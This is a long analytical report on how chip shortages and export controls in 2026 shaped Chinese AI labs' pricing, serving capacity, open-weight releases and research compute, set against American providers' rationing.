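DeepSeek's forecast for V4-Pro was therefore wrong. The price rose in the half-year when new chips were supposed to lower it, and DeepSeek then replaced the model. Low prices returned in September with V4.1-Flash, which is about a third of V4-Pro's size. NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture* links the lower cost to the model's new design. DeepSeek claimed that V4.1-Flash also performed better than V4-Pro. If that holds for a customer's work, the change was an improvement,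 but customers who relied on the larger model's knowledge had to find it elsewhere.

### Low prices and spare capacity

A low price is also weak evidence of ample capacity. In May, according to Digital Pakistan, running Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index on V4-Pro cost about $268. The same tests cost about 12 times as much with GPT-5.5 and 19 times as much with Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek was offering V4-Pro at this low price only a month after describing its high-end computing power as constrained.

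A low price can come from an efficient model, cheap electricity or a willingness to accept losses. Electricity costs less in China than in many parts of the United States (Fortune, 2026). None of these three causes shows how many more customers a provider could serve. A price cut also attracts more users, which worsens any existing shortage.

Prices that change during the day are more informative. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares DeepSeek's pricing to that of electricity markets and cloud computing. Charging twice as much in working hours makes sense if machines are full by day and partly idle at night, but it does not show how large the daytime shortage is. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that the higher prices could also reflect stronger demand and more loyal customers, and that DeepSeek might be testing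 what they would pay. DeepSeek was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to raise its income.

### What Ascend chips delivered by December

Huawei's new chips reached DeepSeek's live service before the end of 2026. On 1 December, DeepSeek published figures for V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950DT and on an unnamed competing chip. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that people in the industry widely believe the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens.

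| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Competing chip |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output tokens per second for each request | 138 | 239 |
| Revenue per chip per hour at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

The Ascend service gave each user 138 tokens per second, more than six times the 20 to 22 that users of DeepSeek's service got in February 2025. The wait for the first token was also short, so users would have little reason to complain about the Chinese chip on either measure.

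The third measure shows how much work each chip did, because the same price list applies to both. The competing chip earned 2.7 times as much per hour, so it processed about 2.7 times as many tokens, weighted by price. That is slightly below Tech Buzz China's estimate that one B300, a newer Nvidia chip, does the work of three to five Ascends. The gap would probably widen if both chips had to serve users at the same speed, because the Ascend was answering each user more slowly, which normally allows higher total output.

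Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, cautions that the figures are DeepSeek's own, cover only two hours, and have not been independently checked. DeepSeek did not disclose what the chips cost to buy, power and maintain. Lower revenue per chip therefore does not show which system is more profitable, as Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes. The figures also omit the number of Ascends in use, which is needed to tell how much of the April shortage Huawei had relieved.

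DeepSeek's total traffic is easier to misread. The company said in October that one cluster processed 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption*. That exceeds the average of about 107 trillion a day across Google's products and is 200 times what DeepSeek reported for one day in February 2025.

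Most of those 155 trillion daily tokens were probably cached input, which takes little computation. If the December cache rate of 97.2 percent applied to the whole total, about 4.3 trillion tokens a day would have been new. New input in February 2025 was about 270 billion tokens a day, so the increase would be roughly 16-fold instead of 200-fold. That is still very fast growth for a company with restricted access to chips, but a comparison with Google's total would require knowing how much of Google's traffic is cached.

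DeepSeek still wants more chips than it has. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reports a plan for a one-gigawatt site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. At the December ratio, those would do the work of about 59,000 of the competing chips.

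DeepSeek's choice of Huawei also increased competition for these chips. After the April release, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. Companies that rent out computing power were trying to place orders too.

### Rationing across China in spring 2026

By April, the shortage extended well beyond Moonshot and DeepSeek. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes developers and cloud companies slowing services, rationing access and raising prices. The details below come from an accompanying digest that Caixin labels as AI-generated, so they are less certain than the article's main finding.

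| Company | Reported measures and failures |
|---|---|
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | Limited sales of its coding plan to 20 percent of the earlier level in January, raised prices in February and March, and gave refunds in April |
| Alibaba | Stopped selling its basic coding package in April, while the premium package often sold out |
| ByteDance | Switched off a phone feature of its Doubao model during the Spring Festival and set periodic quotas on cloud services |
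| Tencent and Baidu | Set periodic quotas on cloud services |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | Had overloaded or suspended API services |
| DeepSeek | Had an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March |

The outage alone would have reduced DeepSeek's availability in March to about 98.4 percent. A single long outage is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than a company's decision to stop selling a product, because a software error can take down a service that has plenty of capacity. Z.ai and Alibaba turned away customers who were ready to pay, which is harder to explain without a chip shortage.

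In April 2026, Alibaba did not have enough infrastructure for its coding customers, even though it runs one of China's largest cloud businesses. In July 2025, Mint had contrasted Alibaba's substantial infrastructure with the shortages at DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Agents were the main reason for the rise in demand. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that tools such as OpenClaw, an agent program that works with different companies' models, need tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. The broker CITIC Securities found that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers, was seven to eight times as high in April as a year earlier. Demand could therefore outgrow a company's capacity even if it added chips quickly.

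### Shortages at American companies

American companies were also rationing that spring. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and imposed rate limits to manage rising demand, according to Fortune (2026), and Chinese developers had followed by raising prices and ending unlimited subscriptions. On 4 April, Anthropic announced that subscriptions to its coding product, Claude Code, would no longer work with outside tools such as OpenClaw. According to Caixin's digest, these tools handled long texts so inefficiently that their token use made the subscriptions unprofitable. This restriction added to the lower quotas at busy hours that Epoch AI had noted.

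The evidence on Google concerns how fast it can expand, not limits on its customers. Caixin's digest lists Google among the companies that depend on TSMC's most advanced chip production lines, where capacity has lagged behind demand. New TSMC factories for these chips will not start production until 2027 or 2028.

Queues form when people want more than a provider can supply at its price. Even the best-supplied companies had them, so a queue for a Chinese service does not by itself show that export controls caused it. K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol and less than a third as much as Claude Fable 5, and a higher price would have shortened its queue without any more chips.

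The shortages nonetheless differed in severity. In the reported American cases, companies kept selling subscriptions but limited how much customers could use them and with which tools. Moonshot and Alibaba stopped selling some subscriptions, and Z.ai reduced sales by 80 percent. The sample is small and companies have different policies, but refusing new customers during rapid growth is expensive for a company that could rent more machines instead.

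DeepSeek raised its prices in August, shortly after OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and that of the mid-range Terra model by 20 percent, according to Global Times. Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase for its Sonnet 5 model. The American companies were trying to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models. Holding down prices encourages use, so the companies very likely had spare capacity to serve these models. But small models such as Luna need little computing power, so their pricing is weak evidence of capacity for the largest ones.

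The two shortages also have different causes. American companies were competing for chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so an increase in TSMC's production would relieve their shortage. It would not directly help Chinese companies while the US restrictions remain.

### The difference in revenue

Revenue affects how quickly a company can add capacity. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists the Chinese companies' main sources of income as consumer apps, access to models, services for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect gains through cloud computing and advertising.

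The same series of estimates puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $109 million a day, slightly more than Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in March. Moonshot has probably grown since, but a few months of growth could not close so large a gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that a year earlier, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

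Revenue is a poor guide to how many tokens a company serves, however. At launch, V4-Pro's list price for output was between a seventh and a ninth of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for their leading models. If Chinese companies sold all their tokens at one-eighth of the American price, they would serve 80 percent as many tokens on a tenth of the revenue, mostly from models that use less compute per token. A tenth of the revenue would still leave them far less money for new chips.

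OpenRouter's figures are the clearest evidence that Chinese models are heavily used. In the week of 23 to 29 November, the Chinese models in its rankings processed about 166 trillion tokens, 11.9 times as many as the American ones, according to HK01. The Chinese models had been ahead for 31 weeks in a row.

These numbers cover only one marketplace, whose users can easily switch to a cheaper model. Many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their usage is not included. OpenRouter accounts for only a small part of even DeepSeek's usage, since DeepSeek's cluster processed nearly as many tokens in one day as all the ranked Chinese models on OpenRouter did in a week. OpenRouter also counts tokens by model rather than by the company running it, so some of this traffic may have run on outside hosts' chips.

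### Open weights and other companies' chips

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, eight days after it stopped selling subscriptions. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes releasing the weights as a way to turn other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage. vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose software runs models on many kinds of chip, was working with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD to support K3 from the first day. Selected partners had begun to test it before the weights became public.

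DeepSeek's V4 reached outside hosts just as quickly. Alibaba Cloud offered both versions at DeepSeek's official prices on the day of release, and Tencent Cloud served them from China and Singapore. Such hosting gives users more places to get the model, but in China it does not necessarily add to the country's total capacity. Alibaba Cloud had stopped selling its basic coding package in the same month, so every chip it used for V4 was unavailable for its own models. An American or European host with Nvidia's newest chips adds capacity that the Chinese developer could not have bought.

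Outside hosts can be short of capacity too. Doubleword, a host that mainly processes work in batches, lists the August version of V4-Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens for immediate answers, the same as DeepSeek's peak price. It describes immediate access as limited. Customers who can wait up to 24 hours pay $1.98, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak price. The delayed service is a full substitute for DeepSeek's own for processing a large collection of documents overnight, but it would be a poor one for a programmer waiting for each answer.

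Open weights also protect users when a developer replaces or withdraws a model. When DeepSeek began sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, anyone with a copy of V4-Pro could still run it. OpenAI's customers cannot keep running a closed model after the company withdraws it.

When an outside host serves a model, the developer gives up part of its business. The host collects the customer's payment, and the developer gets a share only if a licence or contract provides for one. Moonshot has at least one such agreement, with the software company Chinasoft, which builds agents on Kimi models and splits the revenue according to token use. Other companies build the models into their own products. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, according to Fortune (2026).

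When users move to outside hosts, the developer also loses much of the record of their requests. A company that runs its own service can see from these records where its agents fail and, within the limits of its privacy rules, use that information to train its next model. The developer also cannot enforce safeguards, install updates or ensure a minimum speed on machines it does not control.

### The hardware and software that hosts need

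Few users can run the largest open-weight models themselves. In a four-bit format, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, not counting memory for users' caches. Eight of the larger H20s have enough memory for V4-Pro but not for K3. Sixteen would be enough for K3, but at $2 per chip per hour they would cost about $280,000 a year, however few requests they handled.

An efficient service needs many more chips than the minimum that can hold the model. DeepSeek's published inference program, DeepInfer, needs at least 128 chips to serve V4.1-Flash efficiently, 64 for prefill and 64 for decode, according to ServerNews. Even at $2 an hour each, those chips cost about $2.2 million a year. The program runs only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation and Huawei's Ascend 950, so a host with H100s or H20s has to use other software. These requirements favour large hosts with steady traffic and leave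 small companies dependent on them.

Hosts that run the same weights can still offer different services. DeepSeek did not publish its code for managing the KV cache or balancing work between machines, because that code depends on its internal systems. Each host must therefore build its own. In the earlier H20 example, caching cut the number of chips needed for an agent service by three-quarters, so a host with a poor cache would have much higher costs or slower answers. K3's attention method also does not work with ordinary ways of reusing stored text, so Moonshot had to contribute new code to vLLM.

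Small errors in a host's software can also make a model seem less capable. The software must convert each request into tokens in the exact format the model was trained on, and must correctly interpret the model's tool calls. If it makes a mistake, an agent may fail at a task that it completes on the developer's own service. DeepSeek released a separate program for this conversion so that outside hosts would match the behaviour of its official API. A user who runs K3 or V4-Pro on an outside host to compare it with an American model is therefore partly testing the host.

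### Whether scarce chips explain open release

Mint suggested in July 2025 that limited access to chips helps explain why Chinese laboratories publish their models, since outside hosts can serve users that the laboratories cannot. A developer also loses less revenue by sharing a model if it already has to turn customers away. In July 2026 Moonshot had strong demand and no room for new subscribers, which fits this explanation well.

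The main evidence against the idea that chip shortages lead companies to publish their models comes from companies whose release policies do not follow their chip supply. Alibaba published its Qwen models in 2025, when it had a large cloud of its own, and in July 2026 it promised to publish Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters. Its shortage in April 2026 makes the Qwen3.8 promise less clear as evidence, but does not explain the earlier releases. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading models closed while they were rationing access to them. A chip shortage is therefore neither necessary for open release nor enough to cause it.

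The timing does little to settle the question. Three days before Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions, Fortune was already describing K3 as a model that other companies could host, so the pause did not prompt the decision. But Moonshot had known for at least a year that its capacity was limited, and could have planned for it.

DeepSeek said in October that open models and software would make AI services cheaper and more widely available, and would let limited resources move more efficiently between data centres and users' devices. Publication also brings a laboratory attention, outside improvements to its software and a way into foreign markets where customers may not want to send data to China. Scarce chips probably strengthen these motives, because a laboratory that cannot serve all its customers loses less by sharing its model. If so, a Chinese laboratory that acquired enough chips to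 serve them all would have more reason to keep its best model closed.

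## Inference compute inside the laboratory: accounts from developers

A laboratory can use the same chips to answer customers' requests and to help produce its next model. A follower with too few chips has to choose between serving users now and having a better model later. Outsiders cannot observe this choice, so the evidence is mostly company accounts, public statements by developers and remarks by unnamed employees.

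### Why making a model takes inference

In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt each problem many times, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference. If a developer has 100,000 problems and the model makes 64 attempts at each, averaging 20,000 output tokens per attempt, one pass through the problems would generate 128 billion output tokens. That is about three-quarters of what DeepSeek's service generated on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures. If the problems are agent tasks that average 200,000 output tokens per attempt, one pass would equal more than a week of that service's output.

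Developers also use models to write synthetic data, such as practice problems with worked solutions, and as agents that write code and monitor experiments for research staff. Much of this happens outside the final training run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong, the figures were about 12 and 23 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, but the estimates do not show how much of it was inference.

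A follower might be able to skip most of the experiments by copying what has already worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI adds that even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, during which the leaders would make further progress.

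### Dividing a fixed number of chips

A laboratory with 10,000 chips that uses half of them to serve customers has 5,000 left for research. If demand raises the serving share to 80 percent, that leaves 2,000, or 40 percent as many. A research programme that took six months would then take 15, if its speed depends only on the number of chips.

Research can gain chips even as its share shrinks, if the total stock grows fast enough. If the laboratory quadruples its stock while raising the serving share to 80 percent, research gets 8,000 chips, 60 percent more than before. At OpenAI, R&D's share of computing power fell to about half in 2025, with inference taking the rest. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. Even if R&D had used all of it in 2024, it would still have had more than twice as much in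 2025.

Developers can also reassign chips quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own research, shows that in the reinforcement learning it tracked, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week. About 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. DeepSeek relies on the same flexibility when it moves servers from customers to research at night.

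However, serving and training do not always need the same chips. Epoch AI (2026) studied Chinese job advertisements, and its "best guess" is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Such a laboratory can serve customers on Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training. It might also generate reinforcement-learning attempts on domestic chips, since that work is inference too.

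Company accounts offer a check on how much serving takes away from research. Epoch AI has collected figures for three companies:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute for customers | Customers' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

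The two Chinese companies spent a smaller share of their compute budgets on serving customers than Anthropic did. If Z.ai had dropped every customer, it would have gained only about 5 percent more compute for research. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of projections, while the Chinese companies' figures come from share prospectuses.

These accounts predate the surge in demand from coding agents. Turning customers away, as Z.ai did in 2026, can also free chips for research, so a laboratory with long queues may still be using most of its chips to develop its next model.

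### What Chinese developers said in January 2026

The best-known statement that serving crowds out research comes from Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models. He spoke on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing meeting hosted by Tsinghua University and Z.ai (Zhipu). According to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin said that American computing power might exceed China's by a factor of 10 to 100. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, whereas at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute."

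Having fewer chips and using a larger share of them to serve customers are disadvantages that multiply. If a laboratory has a tenth of a rival's chips and uses 80 percent of them to serve customers, while the rival divides its chips evenly between customers and research, the laboratory has only 4 percent as much research compute as the rival.

Lin gave no figures for Alibaba, and the wording of his remarks varies by translation. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint quotes him as saying that delivery takes "most of our resources", which could mean little more than half. Lin also told the meeting that much of his team's work served Alibaba Cloud's varied customers, so his account may fit a cloud company better than a start-up like Z.ai.

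Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, said at the meeting that the gap with the United States might still be widening. The Mint article attributes this to the chip shortage, but the reason Tang gives in the transcript is that most American models are closed, so the success of Chinese open models makes the gap look smaller than it is. His remark is therefore evidence of how a well-informed rival judged the gap, but it provides little evidence about inference compute.

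The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin answered 20 percent and called that "already very optimistic". Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, thought the probability "quite high". Yao named chip manufacturing as a main bottleneck, and also mentioned business customers' reluctance to pay and a shortage of people willing to try unproven research. Lin saw one advantage in scarcity, because it forces a team to design its algorithms and computing systems together.

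Several of these speakers had something to gain from stressing a shortage. The moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for the Chinese industry, and Tang suggested that the government could help free people like Lin to innovate. But Z.ai had sold shares to the public that month, and telling investors that the gap may be growing would not obviously help its share price.

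Visitors heard similar complaints at the laboratories. *A big lesson of my China visit*, in Understanding AI, describes a ten-day tour of Chinese AI companies that included a meeting with Moonshot researchers in Beijing in May 2026. It concludes that compute shortages were holding Chinese AI back, and cites one estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. *Moonshot, Revisited*, another visitor's account in AI Under Heaven, reports that Moonshot's staff believed only compute and open source drive AI forward.

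Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that the hosts of such visits were doing their best to make a good impression. They would be more likely to hide a shortage than to invent one, so their complaints are somewhat more credible. But a laboratory that wants looser export rules also has a reason to complain, and none of these accounts measures how many experiments a laboratory had to give up.

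### The delays reported in November 2026

Reuters reported more specific claims on 26 November 2026, in an article carried by The Standard. Two unnamed people said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month and had not done so. An unnamed person who knows Moonshot's operations said the company expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. That person thought Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027.

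Reuters linked these delays to both the US rule on renting chips abroad and the measures OpenAI and Anthropic take against distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Brookings Institution researcher Kyle Chan explained that obstacles to distillation affect post-training, so they are likely to slow interim releases first. Limits on rented computing power mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind a new flagship model.

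The rule took effect only on 19 November, with a grace period until February for existing services, so it can hardly explain why a model planned for November was late. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and mentioned the rule only as a possible cause of further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The same person said that Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, so by that account GLM-5.5 was not yet late.

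Suppliers and customers act before a deadline, so the rule may have had some effects early. According to press reports that Reuters cites, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries.

Distillation saves a follower some inference compute, because the teacher's owner supplies the chips that generate the training data, but the saving is probably small. The answers in the nearly 200 million exchanges that Anthropic linked to suspected distillation would total 0.4 to 2 trillion tokens if each had between 2,000 and 10,000. DeepSeek's service of February 2025 could have generated that many in 2 to 12 days, and Z.ai or Moonshot could generate that much text with its own models. The safeguards mainly take away the quality of a stronger teacher,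 which more inference chips would only partly replace.

Developers behind the frontier can also switch which models they distill from. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Moonshot has publicly attributed K3's gains to changes in its architecture.

The chip rule is likely to affect some laboratories more than others. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems built around its chips. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on, and Reuters' source said that capacity within China could not replace what the company might lose. Moonshot has been looking for more capacity in Europe, where the licence threshold also applies.

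The people who described the delays to Reuters did so anonymously, and neither company had replied when the report appeared. The Moonshot forecast also assumes a complete loss of foreign computing power, which the rule would not necessarily cause. A large model can also be late for other reasons. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai released that week.

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the two sets of measures together a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times. The founder of an education technology company told the newspaper that firms building applications had barely noticed the restrictions. Few of these firms train their own models, so the restrictions affect them only if the laboratories' services get worse.

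### Agents that do research

Frontier laboratories now use a good deal of inference for their own work. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Across the organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Anthropic reported in September that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform.

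OpenAI values its researchers' use of inference compute at the prices its customers pay. When a company has no spare capacity, those prices also show roughly how much revenue it gives up by letting its researchers use its chips.

A follower could afford agents on this scale, but would have noticeably less to spend on other work. If 500 researchers each used $600 a day, they would spend $300,000 a day, compared with the roughly $1 million a day that Z.ai spent on all its R&D compute in early 2025. A Chinese laboratory running its own cheaper model would pay much less. In the tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro on Nvidia's H20, each chip handled from 4 requests at once with very long texts to 32 with short ones. At those rates, running 30,000 agents at once would take about 940 to 7,500 chips for writing output alone.

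Whether this spending lets the leaders pull away depends on how much better models speed up the making of still better ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- how much extra research effort improves algorithms
- how much better models add to research effort
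- how much better algorithms improve the models

AI progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They describe this as a rough calculation and think the effect has been growing.

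An effect too weak to sustain itself can still favour the leader. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026. If the 9 percent gain per point also held for followers, a laboratory whose agents were that far behind would be about half as productive with the same people and chips. But followers can use other laboratories' models. The Moonshot staff whom AI Under Heaven met had switched to Anthropic's Claude Code for programming around the time of Kimi K2, which gave them a stronger agent and left Moonshot's own chips free.

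Cunningham and colleagues list inference compute as a possible bottleneck. If better models help research only when there is enough compute to run them widely, a shortage of chips weakens the feedback loop between better models and research. The researchers found no public data on the share of R&D spending that goes to inference, so outsiders cannot tell how close the companies are to this limit.

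Their fuller model includes a second loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Serving customers takes chips from research today but can pay for a larger stock next year. Export controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to turn revenue into chips. Money is also scarcer in China. UBS analysts cited by Mint estimated that China's internet leaders made about $57 billion of capital investments in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American peers.

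### Strong models released under scarcity

As of the summer of 2026, there is little evidence that a shortage of serving capacity delays a developer's next model. Moonshot released its models from Kimi K2 to K3 at steady six-month intervals, although its service ran short of capacity after each release. Fortune (2026) described K3 as apparently catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT.

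Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was late. GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models three to four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the delay of the flagship GLM-5.5 will have set Z.ai back less than it seems.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), experts on China's AI industry say the industry is building around its compute constraints. Three of them had attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Such adaptation takes time. According to Mint, DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers while developing its 2026 flagship, found the results unacceptable and turned to Nvidia chips for some of the training. DeepSeek is now reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and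 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the next Qwen generation is training on Alibaba's own chips.

These successes are limited evidence because they do not show how much stronger the models would have been with more research compute, and because Moonshot trained its models while it could still rent large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the leading Western developers' level. At Moonshot's old pace, Kimi K4 would appear in January, before the licence deadline in February. Even if K4 appeared on schedule, it would not test the forecast of year-long intervals, which concerns models trained after access to foreign chips has ended.
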